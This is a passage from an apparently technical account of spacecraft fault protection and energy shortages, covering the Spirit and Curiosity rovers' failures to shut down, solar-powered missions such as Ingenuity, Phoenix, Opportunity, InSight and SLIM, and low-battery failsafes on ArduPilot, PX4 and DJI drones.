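The researchers also excluded cascading events, in which one safe mode leads to another. Some of these happen because the first recovery didn't fix the problem, so excluding them makes recovery look more dependable than it is. The average recovery time also leaves out any spacecraft that never recovers.

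Even a complete count wouldn't show how many spacecraft safe mode has saved. A false alarm and a narrow escape each count as one event, and operators don't leave a spacecraft in danger to see whether it would survive. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter might have survived its low voltage without stopping work, or it might have run out of power in Mars's shadow. A low count could also mean either that the spacecraft is reliable or that its thresholds detect faults too late.

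## Case reports: two Mars rovers that could not shut down

Two of the failures missing from that data set nearly ended their missions. The rover Spirit stayed on in January 2004 because its computer could not shut down, and the same thing happened to its successor Curiosity in February 2013. Both failures involved flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and neither involved a faulty battery.

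Rovers depend on sleep to recharge. *Dreaming on Mars* (Lee and Donaldson, 2013) reports that Curiosity spends about 70 percent of its time asleep with its main computer off. Spirit ran on solar panels, so it also had to store enough energy by day to survive the night. *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection* (Neilson, 2005) explains that this need shaped the rover's fault protection. Spirit normally shut down at about 15:30 local solar time and woke when the morning sun reached its panels, with short wake-ups in between to communicate with orbiters.

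### How deleted files kept Spirit awake

The fullest account is Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. Reeves was Spirit's software architect, and Neilson led the design of its fault protection.

Spirit stored its pictures and measurements as files in flash memory. Each time the computer started, it built an index of those files in working memory, which loses its contents when the power is off. The indexing software came from a commercial supplier and had a design flaw. Deleting a file freed its space in flash memory but left a record of the file, and the index included that record. If a folder had once held 1,000 files and the team deleted 900 of them, the index still needed room for 1,000.

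The index started with 256 kilobytes of working memory. When it needed more, it took another 256 kilobytes from a shared pool that normally had about 4 megabytes free, enough for about 16 additions. Engineers could limit this growth with a setting, but the setting was wrong, so the index could take the whole pool.

A second wrong setting determined what happened when the pool ran out. The attempt to create a file should simply have failed. Instead, the operating system suspended the task that had made the request, without reporting an error. (A task is one of the many programs that share the computer's time.)

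The suspended task was holding a lock on the file system. A lock lets only one task at a time change shared data, and the others wait until that task releases it. The suspended task couldn't release the lock, so every task that needed the files kept waiting. The rover could no longer send recorded data. At times its radio sent the same block of data repeatedly, because the task that prepared new blocks was also waiting.

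A health monitor continuously checked for suspended tasks and reset the computer when it found one. A reset fixes many software faults by clearing working memory, but the cause of this one was in flash memory. The restarted software rebuilt the same oversized index, filled the pool again, and suspended the same task the next time that task tried to create a file.

Shutting down also required the lock, because the software had to make sure nothing was still using the flash memory before it cut the power. It waited for the lock with no time limit, so the shutdown never finished and the computer stayed on.

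### Fifteen minutes, fifteen minutes, an hour

If Spirit's software hit a severe error while starting up, it delayed the next reset so that people on Earth had time to step in. The delays lasted 15, 15 and 60 minutes, and then the pattern repeated. The rover could receive commands and use its radio during each delay. Without the delays, the computer might have restarted too often for the team to get a command through.

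At that pace the computer restarts almost 50 times a sol. A reset cuts off any 30-minute radio session that doesn't start in the first half of the hour-long delay, so only one-third of possible start times work. Until the team knew about the resets, these interruptions looked like a radio fault.

### From sol 18 to sol 21

On the morning of January 21, 2004 (sol 18, counting from landing), Spirit was testing a motor that moves a mirror in one of its instruments. The test created many small files about the motor's movements, the index ran out of memory, and the first reset followed. On Earth, the signal stopped 14 minutes early, and the team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra.

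Spirit then missed several planned transmissions but responded to a command to send a "beep", a short signal with no data. Unlike a beep, an ordinary communication session created a summary file, which could trigger the fault. The resets had also erased the computer's record of where its main antenna was pointing. When Spirit next tried to use that antenna, a separate fault response switched the radio to a much slower data rate, which also puzzled the team.

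The continuous resets probably began early on sol 19, when an orbiter received two minutes and 20 seconds of filler and no data. On sol 20 a session finally ran to its full length because it fell within an hour-long delay. The data showed many resets. The electronics were also warmer and the battery charge lower than predicted, so the rover had probably been awake all night.

The team commanded Spirit to shut down, and its signal stopped when it should have. To check that the rover was asleep, they waited 50 minutes and commanded a beep. A sleeping rover would not have received the command, but Spirit sent the beep. It was still awake, and the end of the earlier signal had shown only that the radio session was over.

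Next the engineers tried to cancel the night's radio sessions to save energy, but Earth had already set below Spirit's horizon, so the commands didn't arrive. They then asked the orbiter teams to turn off the beacons that prompted Spirit's radio to transmit. This saved some energy without relying on the faulty computer.

During the night, the low charge triggered a software response to shut the rover down, but the shutdown got stuck like the earlier attempts. The last safeguard was the battery charger board, separate hardware that kept the batteries from draining completely. Between 4:28 and 6:15 on sol 21, it disconnected them from the rover's electronics, and the computer turned off. The mission clock kept time because it drew its power directly from the batteries.

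Sunlight on the panels restarted Spirit at 8:57. The team had been repeatedly sending a command for what engineers called "crippled mode", in which the software starts without its flash memory. Hardware alone processes this command and sets a marker that the software reads when it starts, so the command can get through even if the software is in trouble. The software then creates an empty file system in working memory under the usual name, so the other programs run without any changes. Because this file system holds no old files, its index stays small.

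Shortly after 11:00, the team reset the computer so that it would start in this mode. At 12:20 they commanded Spirit to shut down for 24 hours, then commanded it to send two beeps. This time they received no signal. Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was due to land within 12 hours.

### Back to work by sol 33

The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to send the command again every sol. They could do this only between the solar wake-up at about 9:00 and Earth set at 15:30. Each transmission also used energy that the batteries needed.

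| Sol | Step in the recovery |
|---|---|
| 21 | Spirit starts without flash memory and obeys a shutdown command |
| 25 | Engineers recalibrate the main antenna, which speeds up communication |
| 27 | They delete old files and folders left from the flight to Mars, and Spirit starts normally without resetting |
| 31 | They shut Spirit down early to charge the batteries fully and cool the electronics |
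| 32 | In a session planned to last nine hours, they erase the flash memory in small pieces and rebuild the file system |
| 33 | Normal science work resumes |

Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) shows that by January 26 engineers suspected that too many files were causing the problem. The successful start on sol 27 was good evidence that they were right. They still allowed for a hardware fault, so they erased the memory in pieces and checked both stored copies of the flight software after each one.

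Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode, an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission, Spirit might well have been lost. The rover kept working for about six years, until it ran short of energy in a cold winter. Opportunity later had flash-memory trouble too, and continued operating by keeping its data in working memory, according to JPL's *Opportunity working in no flash mode for now*.

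### Provisional settings and unread data

The settings that let the index grow were meant to be temporary. Some of the software team knew that the index could take memory from the shared pool, and they planned to measure how much it took during testing before choosing final values. Testing produced no errors, other work seemed more urgent, and nobody chose the final values. The engineers concluded that teams should keep a formal list of unfinished items, so that someone has to close each one or decide to leave it open.

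A JPL design rule allowed programs to claim shared memory only while the computer was starting up. Following it would have prevented the failure, but the team enforced it for software written at JPL and not for the commercial file software, which no developer was assigned to review. The file software also borrowed and returned memory in normal use, which was harmless but made people less suspicious when they saw free memory fall.

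The mission rehearsals did not expose the fault because they were too short and produced fewer files, and fewer kinds of file, than real work on Mars did. The test rovers also started with fewer files than Spirit had on its first sol. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything but a longer test would have helped. It would have had to run for more than 11 sols, which the schedule did not allow.

Yet a later look at the data from one rehearsal showed the loss of memory. Spirit had also been recording its free memory since launch, but the figures had low priority, came in a format that the usual analysis tools didn't read, and most of the software team didn't know about them. So the test had partly succeeded, and a simple automatic alarm on free memory could have caught the problem before landing.

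The mission now set such an alarm itself. If free memory fell to 800 kilobytes, the team would stop all science and engineering work. New software in April 2004 made several other changes:

- The computer removed the records of deleted files each time it started.
- After several resets, it went into crippled mode without waiting for a command.
- A shutdown waited only a limited time for the flash memory.
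- If the shutdown still failed, the hardware alarm clock forced the power off. At night, the rover would then stay off until sunrise.

The engineers thought the correct design was to limit the index's memory, but they did not add a limit. Although it was easy to program, they didn't know how the file software would behave when it reached the limit, and the long testing needed to find out would have delayed the update for a rover with a short expected life. The last two changes on the list protect the battery even if an unknown fault blocks the shutdown again.

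### Curiosity on sol 200

Curiosity has a generator like Perseverance's, so darkness was not a threat, but its main computer still had to turn off several times a day to let the batteries recharge.

On February 27, 2013, six months after landing, Curiosity reported errors in its flash memory that it could not correct. Several software tasks had hung (stopped making progress without ending), and the computer could not turn off for its recharge. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) reports that the rover made contact at every scheduled time that day but sent only its current status, not recorded data. The status reports showed that it had not gone to sleep as planned.

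Curiosity's watchdog timers should have rebooted the computer, but the software kept restarting the timers even though several of its tasks had hung. A watchdog timer runs out only if the code that restarts it stops running, so it can miss a hang in other tasks. The rover's software has more than 1,000 monitors and 39 automatic responses (Benowitz, 2014, *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*), but none of them ended the problem.

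Engineers estimated that the rover would brown out in three to six days. If it started at 80 percent charge, it would have lost 13 to 27 percentage points a day. The imaginary rover described earlier uses 40 points in one long working stretch, so this loss would not have looked alarming on the first day. A low-battery alarm would have detected the problem late, when less energy was left to fix it.

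Within 16 hours of the first error message, controllers sent a command that bypassed the flight software and made the backup computer take over. They then waited for a signal that it had worked. CBS News' *Did life ever exist on Mars?* describes more than four anxious minutes of silence. The rover came up in safe mode, as expected.

The swap left Curiosity without a working spare, 35 days before a solar conjunction that would stop all commands for 25 sols. The backup had the same flight software and the same kind of flash memory as the computer that had just failed. In mid-March the rover went into safe mode again because of a software problem, according to JPL's *New Curiosity 'Safe Mode' Status Expected to be Brief* (2013). *Six Years and 184 Tickets* (Holloway, Denison and colleagues) lists a permanent software patch on sol 217 and a full new version on sol 264.

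The investigation traced the memory errors to a single chip, which either had a poor connection or was a commercial part that had failed early. Wear was not the cause, since the memory had been through only about 50 erase cycles, 12 of them before launch, and should have lasted for 100,000. Software errors then made the effects of the bad chip worse.

Engineers found this out because the failed computer could report its condition without its main software running. They sealed off the bad part of its memory and kept the computer as a spare with half the storage. They needed it in 2018, when the other computer stopped storing data (NASA, *Curiosity Rover to temporarily switch 'brains'*, 2018). One of the two computers later lost its main flash memory altogether. *R-Hope* (Peper, Byrne and Holloway, 2021) explains how engineers moved its files to a chip with 1.5 percent of the capacity to keep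 the computer available as a "lifeboat".

### A limit on time awake

After the 2013 failure, engineers added another watchdog to Curiosity's software to limit how long the computer can stay awake at a stretch. It needs only a clock, whereas an ordinary watchdog relies on the software to show when it is unhealthy. A clock is enough because a computer that stays on too long endangers the battery even when its software is healthy.

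The limit must be longer than any normal working day but short enough to leave a useful charge. The imaginary rover loses 8 percentage points of charge per hour awake. If it starts at 90 percent, an 8-hour limit stops it at 26 percent and a 10-hour limit at 10 percent. Operators also need a way to raise the limit for unusual work. An 8-hour limit would have interrupted Spirit's repair on sol 32 before the end of its planned nine hours, possibly while the flash memory was half erased.

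The action taken at the limit also matters. Restarting the computer would not have helped Spirit, which had been restarting for days. The alarm clock change of April 2004 was safer because it cut the power, and at night kept it off until morning. The change also used hardware, whereas Curiosity's new watchdog is part of the flight software, so a severe enough software failure could disable it.

### Protections that failed with the fault

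When one fault disables several protections at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose that each of two protections fails one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000, but if a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, that rises to about one time in 925.

| Protection | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit: reset after a software fault | The same files in flash memory | The fault came back each time |
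| Spirit: second copy of the software | The same files and the same settings | The fault came back each time |
| Spirit: shutdown at low charge | The lock that the suspended task held | The computer stayed on |
| Spirit: battery charger board | Its own circuit | It disconnected the batteries |
| Spirit: start without flash memory | Hardware to take the command, software to read the marker | The team regained control |
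| Curiosity: watchdog timers | Restarts from partly hung software | The timers never ran down |
| Curiosity: command to swap computers | Hardware, and people to send it | The backup took over |
| Curiosity: backup computer | Separate hardware, but the same software | It worked, with another safe mode in March |

Spirit's second copy of its software is the clearest example of a spare that added little. The computer alternated between the two copies, which would have helped if one had been damaged, but both contained the same error and read the same files. The alternation did give the engineers a clue, because damage to one copy could not explain resets that happened with both.

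Curiosity's backup computer differed more from the one it replaced because it had its own memory chips. The bad chip therefore did not affect it, but the next software error still could. If Curiosity's trouble had come only from software and settings, as Spirit's did, the backup might have developed it too.

Spirit's battery board worked without contact with Earth or a diagnosis, but it could only cut the power. The hardware commands also worked, and they could get a rover working again, but only if its receiver was on, Earth was above the horizon and somebody knew which command to send. On sol 20, Spirit's team knew which sessions to cancel but could not reach the rover. The battery board protected it overnight until they could.

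Crippled mode wasn't fully independent of the software either. It worked because the software read the marker before running the part that failed. A fault earlier in the startup could have made the mode useless.

### Two accounts by insiders

Nearly all of this information comes from people who built or operated the rovers and had access to the data and code. The repairs also tested their explanations. Deleting the old files and folders ended Spirit's resets, and sealing off the bad memory made Curiosity's first computer usable again. The reports are therefore strong evidence of how each failure happened.

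The published accounts explain less well why nobody prevented the failure. Reeves and Neilson mainly blame the schedule, which allowed three years from concept to launch. An outside review by Leckrone, Null and colleagues, *Mars Exploration Rover Flight Operations Technical Consultation* (2009), gives this some support. Experts who visited in December 2003 found significant development and debugging still to do in the weeks before landing, though they were studying staff fatigue, not the file system. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) attributes the failure to the incorrect settings, while Reeves and Neilson call the supplier's design error the root cause. Both were necessary for the failure, but JPL was responsible only for the settings.

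Hindsight also makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. In NASA's *Secrets of the Mars Rovers* (2023), JPL's chief engineer Rob Manning says that more than half the time, engineers work around the defects they find instead of fixing them. Spirit's memory settings were one unfinished item among many. Reeves and Neilson don't say how many of the others turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell from their report whether the team set its priorities badly or was unlucky.

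Accounts disagree about how close Curiosity came to being lost. At the time, the mission scientist Ken Herkenhoff wrote that the problem did "not sound very serious", though he admitted knowing few of the details (*Sol 201 Update On Curiosity From USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff*). Lakdawalla (2013), in *Very brief Curiosity update, sol 205*, called it inconvenient but not life-threatening. Four years later, Manning told CBS News that within an hour the radio would have gone off forever. The engineers' estimate of three to six days is the better guide to the battery, because it comes from a technical investigation. Manning may have meant a different danger, since he spoke of the radio and not of the charge, but he didn't explain why the radio would go off so soon.

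The lessons from Spirit did not prevent a similar failure on Curiosity nine years later, even though some of the same people were involved. Neilson went on to write *Curiosity's Fault Tolerant Wakeup and Shutdown Design* (2014) with James Donaldson, about the function that had failed on both rovers. Spirit's team had fixed the wait for the lock and added a hardware timer as a backup. On Curiosity, a different fault blocked the shutdown, and people again had to intervene.

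Both rovers also kept transmitting while they were in trouble, so engineers could work out what had happened. A rover that drained its battery and never transmitted again would leave them much less evidence. Published cases may therefore make commands from Earth seem more reliable than they are, because those commands helped in the cases that engineers were able to explain.

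## Case reports: solar-powered spacecraft short of energy

Spirit and Curiosity had enough energy but could not stop using it. A solar-powered spacecraft can run short even when its power system works perfectly, because dust, winter or an awkward landing reduces the sunlight on its panels. Its operators then have to give up heat, science, contact with Earth or some of the spacecraft's remaining life. If they don't choose in time, the equipment shuts off anyway in an unplanned order.

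### Ingenuity runs out before dawn

NASA designed the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five test flights over 30 sols. By the start of May 2022, it had worked on Mars for more than a year and made 28 flights. It weighed 1.8 kg and carried a small solar panel and six lithium-ion batteries. The batteries had to power its heaters through nights of about −80°C, and the heaters came on when the batteries cooled to −15°C.

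The Ingenuity helicopter missed its radio sessions with the Perseverance rover, its only link to Earth, on May 3 and 4. One chip ran the helicopter's heaters, kept the time, switched the other electronics on and off, and turned the helicopter on for these sessions. NASA explained that month that the chip lost power when the battery's charge fell below a set limit during the night. The heaters went off and the clock reset. When the Sun recharged the battery the next day, Ingenuity turned on and transmitted at times when the rover wasn't listening.

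In NASA's *Ingenuity Adapts for Mars Winter Operations*, team lead Teddy Tzanetos reports that later in May the helicopter reached sunset with about 68 percent charge but needed at least 70 percent to keep everything powered until morning. He expected the shortfall to grow from 2 to 7 percentage points by the winter solstice in July because sunlight was weakening, dust was increasing and the nights were getting colder.

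If the helicopter used 70 points evenly over 14 hours without useful sunlight, it would use 5 points an hour. A shortfall of 2 points would then cut the power 24 minutes too early, and a shortfall of 7 points would cut it 84 minutes too early. Losing power for 24 minutes resets the clock just as completely as losing it all night, so a small energy shortage was enough to break off contact, even though the radio and the battery both worked.

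### Giving up heat to save charge

Controllers had Perseverance spend almost all of the next sol, May 5, listening for the helicopter. The signal came at 11:45 a.m. local time. Ingenuity sent little data, to save energy, but enough to show that it was healthy and its battery was 41 percent charged. The search was possible because the rover was within radio range and its generator didn't depend on sunlight.

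The team then lowered the temperature at which the heaters switched on, from −15°C to −40°C, so the helicopter would shut down quickly at night instead of using up its charge on heat. The engineers hoped that after several sols the battery would hold enough charge to get through a normal night. The change exposed the electronics to much deeper cold, and many of the parts were ordinary commercial ones not designed for such temperatures.

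The new setting did not bring back normal nights. Later in May, Tzanetos wrote that it would be extremely hard or impossible to keep the electronics warm overnight, whatever the team did with the thermostat. This makes the choice look better, because the alternative was worse than it seemed. If the battery was going to run out before dawn anyway, heating the electronics in the evening would have shortened the cold spell without preventing it, and left less charge for the morning.

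Tests on a few components suggested that some might survive the winter, but the team could not predict how it would affect the electronics as a whole. They therefore gave priority to copying the helicopter's data to the rover. By sol 446 they had transferred about 3,500 megabits, including flight records and color pictures from the last eight flights. Only about 400 megabits of less important data remained on the helicopter. The team then prepared to fly again, starting with a high-speed spin of the rotors on the ground.

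### Restarting from a dead battery

Ingenuity could recover from a complete loss of power because of what engineers called the Lazarus circuit, which chief engineer Travis Brown describes in NASA's *Perseverance’s Four-Legged Companion is Ready*. In the morning, power from the solar panel first ran the heaters that thawed the frozen battery, then charged the battery. The circuit started the electronics only after that. Without the correct time, the computer tried to contact the rover 2 hours and 15 minutes after the first power-on.

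The time of that first power-on varied with the charge, wind, dust and temperature. Each sol, the team predicted when the helicopter would power on and had the rover search for its signal around that time. Once they made contact, they reset the clock, and Ingenuity could follow a schedule until it lost power again that night.

This went on for about 260 sols. The inclinometer, which measures tilt, failed soon after the winter routine began. The team flew one checkout flight before the worst of the winter, none for the next two months, and only short flights after that. Dust storms kept delaying the recovery. In late January 2023 the helicopter finally stayed powered through a whole night, and it was soon ending its sols with more than 90 percent charge.

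Ingenuity made 44 of its 72 flights after that first loss of contact, which is good evidence for the value of a restart that needs no clock, stored charge or command from Earth. It is weaker evidence that the cold was an acceptable risk in general, because it comes from one helicopter, which lost its inclinometer. Nobody knows whether the inclinometer would have lasted longer with the old heater setting.

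The first brownout was unplanned. The team expected the later ones and had a routine for them, but could not prevent them. Each night, the team chose to keep using the helicopter even though it might not wake up.

### Phoenix and a plan overtaken by the weather

The Phoenix lander reached the Martian arctic in May 2008 for a 90-day mission. Five months later, as autumn set in, its panels were producing less power while its heaters needed more. JPL's *NASA's Phoenix Mission Faces Survival Challenges* describes the team's plan to turn off heaters one at a time over several weeks.

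| Order | What the heater warmed | What the team expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robotic arm, its camera and an instrument that baked soil samples | Save 250 Wh per sol and end the digging |
| 2 | A unit for firing small explosive charges, unused since landing | Gain four to five days |
| 3 | The main camera and the weather instruments | Most would keep working on heat from their own electronics |
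| 4 | The spacecraft and its batteries (one of two such heaters) | Leave the last heater to run until the power was gone |

The team planned to use the saved energy for the camera and weather instruments. Before switching off the arm's heater, they parked the arm with a probe in the soil, because the probe needed no heater and could keep measuring for weeks.

The team announced the plan on October 28, and late that day a low-power fault put Phoenix into safe mode. JPL's *Phoenix Mission Status Report* describes nights of −96°C, dust and ice clouds that dimmed the Sun, and battery heaters coming on for the first time. Engineers had expected that a fault could happen, but not that the lander would switch to its backup electronics and shut down one of its two batteries.

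*Odyssey's going to start listening for Phoenix* (Lakdawalla, 2010) gives the likely reason, reposted from Mark Lemmon's page at Texas A&M University. The lander's software had registered a possible battery failure, but the battery was fine. A response meant for broken hardware had disconnected it just when the lander was short of energy. Engineers restarted the charging within hours of hearing about the fault, and JPL thought it unlikely that any energy was lost. The engineers also turned off two heaters at once instead of one and canceled the next morning's radio sessions.

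Within days, Phoenix's batteries were running flat overnight. Engineers had written a "Lazarus mode" in case the lander revived after the winter. In this mode, the lander would wake on solar power alone, listen for an orbiter for 2 hours, sleep for 19 and try again. That cycle is about 3 hours and 40 minutes shorter than a Martian day, so the listening period would come earlier in the day each time and eventually coincide with an orbiter's pass.

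But the mode needed the batteries to last through the 19 hours of sleep. They emptied every night, so the cycle restarted each morning and Phoenix listened as soon as there was enough light, which was too early for the orbiters to make reliable contact. Ingenuity's wake-up also depended on the Sun, but a rover parked nearby could listen for hours, whereas an orbiter soon passes out of range. JPL's *Phoenix Mission Status Report* (2008) says controllers planned to have the orbiters call the lander as often as feasible, and one got through on October 30.

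The Phoenix lander sent its last signal on November 2, 2008. According to JPL's *NASA Finishes Listening for Phoenix Mars Lander* (2008), the team stopped listening on November 29, a date it had picked weeks earlier because solar conjunction was starting and the arctic Sun would be too weak afterward. After sunlight returned in 2010, an orbiter listened for Phoenix during 211 passes and detected no signal. JPL's *Phoenix Mars Lander Is Silent, New Image Shows Damage* reports signs of severe ice damage to the solar panels.

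### Opportunity out of reach

Opportunity's team had even fewer options. On May 30, 2018, an orbiter detected a dust storm heading toward the rover, and within a week the team had cut the rover's work to a minimum. JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) reports the amount of dust in the air as tau. When the Sun is overhead, the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is e^(−tau). Tau at the rover's location was usually 0.5, which means that 61 percent of direct sunlight got through. On June 10 it was 10.8, which means that only about one part in 49,000 did. Some scattered light also reaches the panels, but JPL's engineers predicted that the rover could not recharge until tau fell below 2.

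The rover sent its last signal that day. Engineers assumed that its battery had dropped below 24 V and that it had turned off everything except its clock, which would wake the computer now and then to check the charge. JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018) describes two other faults they prepared for. If the clock had stopped, the rover could estimate the time from changes in sunlight. After a long silence from Earth, it would try different ways to communicate, much as Cassini would have.

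The engineers had reasons for optimism. The batteries had been in fairly good condition, summer was beginning where the rover was, and dust in the air keeps the nights warmer. One analysis suggested that the electronics and batteries would stay warm enough to work. The team called the rover several times a week and recorded radio signals from Mars during most of the rover's daylight hours.

The team gave up on February 12, 2019, after sending more than a thousand commands, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019). Rayl (2019) puts the number at more than 835. Tzanetos later said that cold electronics were believed to have caused the loss, which would mean that the analysis was wrong, but the rover sent no data that could settle the question. The team had decided when to stop the science and later when to stop calling, but in between it could make no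 decisions about the rover's energy because no commands were getting through.

### InSight's last months of science

The InSight lander had recorded more than 1,300 marsquakes since 2018. By June 2022, dust had covered its solar panels, and the seismometer was the only instrument still running. The team expected fault protection to shut it off by the end of the month, after which the lander would survive until about December without taking measurements.

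JPL's *NASA’s InSight Gets a Few Extra Weeks of Mars Science* (2022) announced that the team would instead turn off fault protection and run the seismometer until the battery could no longer support it, probably in late August or early September. In effect, they would trade three or four months of the lander's life for two more months of measurements. Project manager Chuck Scott saw little point in saving energy to "operate the lander with no science benefit". JPL also warned that the lander would have no protection against sudden events that left controllers no time to respond.

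Leaving the protection on would help the spacecraft survive in safe mode, but that was of little use unless a strong gust cleaned the panels and restored power. In autumn 2022, NASA said such a cleaning was possible but unlikely. By then the team had turned the protection off, and the panels were producing less than 20 percent of their original power. The seismometer was still in use, although the plan had predicted it would have stopped by then.

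The benefit is hard to measure because both announcements give the number of marsquakes as "more than 1,300", which doesn't show how many were detected in the extra time. The announcements also give the managers' reasons without mentioning whether anyone on the team disagreed.

### SLIM, switched off with charge left

Japan's SLIM lander ran short of energy because it landed in the wrong position. On January 20, 2024, one of its two main engines lost most of its thrust about 50 meters above the Moon. SLIM still landed gently, but it came to rest upside down with its solar panels facing west, away from the morning Sun. The panels and battery worked, but the lander had to run on the battery alone, which would last a few hours.

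The SLIM team had prepared a procedure for a landing without solar power. *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing* (Sakai, 2024), written by the project manager, gives the sequence of events in Japanese time.

| Time | What the team did |
|---|---|
| 0:20 to 1:30 | Downloaded the landing data and turned off heaters and other unneeded equipment |
| 1:30 to 1:50 | Switched to NASA's ground antennas and tried to reduce the radio's power use |
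| 1:50 to 2:35 | Checked the remaining charge and decided to use the science camera |
| 2:57 | Disconnected the battery at about 12 percent charge |

Draining the battery further could have ruined it and made a restart impossible. Tasker adds in *Landing on the Moon* that the team had chosen the 12 percent cutoff in advance and that Miyazawa Yu, the control room supervisor that night, sent the command. The procedure had left out the camera to put the data first. Once the data were safe, the team used the spare charge for pictures but did not move the cutoff.

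That left the wheel of filters, which let the camera take pictures at different wavelengths, untested. Project scientist Sawai Shujiro was concerned but agreed to stop, partly after "considering the complexion of the person in charge of the power supply".

The team hoped that sunlight would reach the panels in the lunar afternoon, if the midday heat of more than 120°C didn't destroy the electronics first. They regained contact with SLIM eight days after landing. Before sunset it observed ten rocks and two patches of soil, each at ten wavelengths, so the untested filter wheel worked. Sakai (2024) reports in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing* that SLIM also worked again after three lunar nights, which it was not designed to survive.

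Stopping at 12 percent battery charge may have helped SLIM recover, but nobody knows whether it would have restarted from an empty battery. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, found it hard even to explain how the lander had survived the lunar nights.

### Accidents and decisions

Whether a low charge is an accident or a decision depends on what people did beforehand, which a battery gauge can't show. The SLIM team knew what it would lose by stopping at 12 percent charge and what it might lose by going on, and a named supervisor gave the order. InSight's managers announced in advance that they would shorten the lander's life and explained why. Ingenuity's team learned of the first brownout from a missed radio session and then had to work out what had happened.

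An energy shortage can be unplanned even when the team has accepted the risk. Tzanetos said the Ingenuity team had always known that winter and dust would be hard on the helicopter, and the team kept flying it long after the planned 30 sols. The people in charge had accepted that they might lose it, although they had not chosen to let its battery run out that night. Phoenix's engineers had also expected its low-power fault.

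Using up the reserve was also easier to justify for InSight than it would be for Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which other missions depend on. InSight had already met its science goals, and the main loss would fall on its managers' own mission. People made the decision to turn off InSight's protection. If the lander's software had been able to turn it off whenever the protection interfered with the seismometer, the battery would have drained in the same way, but nobody would have weighed the extra measurements against the lander's life.

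After that, the team had to do by hand what fault protection had done automatically. When a regional dust storm cut InSight's power further that autumn, the team turned the seismometer off and restarted it after the storm passed. This worked because the power fell slowly enough for them to notice and send a command. A sudden drop between two radio sessions could have ended the mission before anyone knew.

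## Deployed drones: low-battery rules and accident reports

A drone pilot may have less than a minute to decide how to use the last of the battery, whereas the managers of the InSight lander had weeks. Manufacturers therefore program the decision in advance, usually in two stages. While the battery still holds enough charge for the trip, the drone automatically flies back to its takeoff point, a maneuver called return-to-home. If it is still in the air when the charge is almost gone, it lands wherever it is.

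### Two stages in open-source software

ArduPilot and PX4 are free autopilot programs that people install on drones they build or adapt. *Default Battery Failsafe Level* is an early discussion among developers. One of them had recommended a threshold of 3.5 V per battery cell without knowing that the drone would land on the spot at that voltage. In the discussion, this developer proposed that the drone return home at 3.5 V and land at 3.2 V.

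ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes the current version of the failsafe for multirotors. The failsafe triggers if the voltage stays below a threshold for 10 seconds, or if the remaining capacity falls below a set amount, for which ArduPilot suggests 20 percent of a full battery. The owner chooses whether the drone then returns home, lands, goes to a landing point in its flight plan, only sounds an alarm, or stops its motors, which ArduPilot calls dangerous. If the drone is set to return but can't determine its position, it lands. A second, lower pair of thresholds has its own action, normally landing, but setting those thresholds to zero turns this stage off.

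ArduPilot's default voltage threshold is 10.5 V, which is 3.5 V per cell for a three-cell battery but only 1.75 V per cell for a six-cell one. PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* gives 3.0 V as the level that damages a lithium-polymer cell in flight, so a six-cell drone would probably fall before its battery reached ArduPilot's default. The owner of a six-cell drone has to raise the threshold for it to give any protection. According to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, the version for ground vehicles leaves both thresholds off by default. This is less dangerous because a ground vehicle with a flat battery just stops.

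The 10-second delay is a persistence filter like those on spacecraft, but a long climb can outlast it, so ArduPilot can also correct for voltage sag under load. A developer explains in *Can someone help me understand the BATT_FS_VOLTSRC parameter?* that the software estimates the battery's resistance from the voltage drop when current rises. It then adds the current times the resistance to the measured voltage, which might raise a reading of 10.4 V to 11 V and keep the failsafe from triggering.

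One user in *BATT_FS_VOLTSRC Parameter Value* tried both settings with a threshold of 21 V. The drone flew for 11 minutes and used 51 percent of its battery on raw voltage, compared with 17 minutes and 81 percent with the correction. These were single flights on different days, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The correction removes some protection, because the motors run on the actual voltage. A weak battery can pass the corrected test and still cause a brownout in a hard climb.

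PX4 instead estimates the percentage of charge left. It combines the sag-corrected voltage with a running count of the charge used, and gives the voltage more weight as the battery empties, in case the count started from a wrong value. Skydio, an American drone maker, uses PX4's names for its low-battery settings. Its *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists defaults of 15 percent for a warning, 7 percent for "critical" and 5 percent for "emergency". An older copy of PX4's *Parameter Reference* also gives 7 percent for the critical level.

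PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends a setting that makes the drone return at the critical battery level and land at the emergency level. Owners can also choose only a warning, an immediate landing at the critical level or, for a drone with a parachute, a shutdown at the emergency level. Before most failsafe actions, the drone holds its position for a set number of seconds so that the pilot can take over by switching flight modes. Moving the control sticks during this hold does not affect the failsafe.

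A drone that draws 20 A from a 5,000 mAh battery can fly for 15 minutes on a full charge, so at 7 percent it has 63 seconds left. If it is 1.2 km from home and flies at 10 meters per second in still air, it needs two minutes to return and another 40 seconds to descend. It starts back, reaches 5 percent after 18 seconds and lands about a kilometer from home.

PX4's recommended setting therefore also checks the remaining flight time. The software estimates how long the return will take, including any climb, the descent and a safety margin, and starts the return when the battery has only that much time left. Even without the margin, the example drone would turn back at about 18 percent. Once the return has started, it continues even if the estimate improves.

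The check needs the battery's capacity to calculate the time left, and for many batteries the owner has to enter it. If the owner doesn't, the check never triggers, and PX4 doesn't warn that it is missing. The same happens when the drone has no valid position or uses some ways of returning along a planned route. In these cases, only the fixed levels protect the drone.

### What DJI lets the pilot cancel

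DJI, a large Chinese manufacturer, sells drones with these rules built in. According to DJI's *Mavic Pro User Manual* (2016), the software sets low-battery thresholds based on the drone's current altitude and distance from home. When the charge reaches the return threshold, the pilot gets a warning and a ten-second countdown. If the pilot does nothing, the drone flies home. The pilot can cancel the return with a button on the controller.

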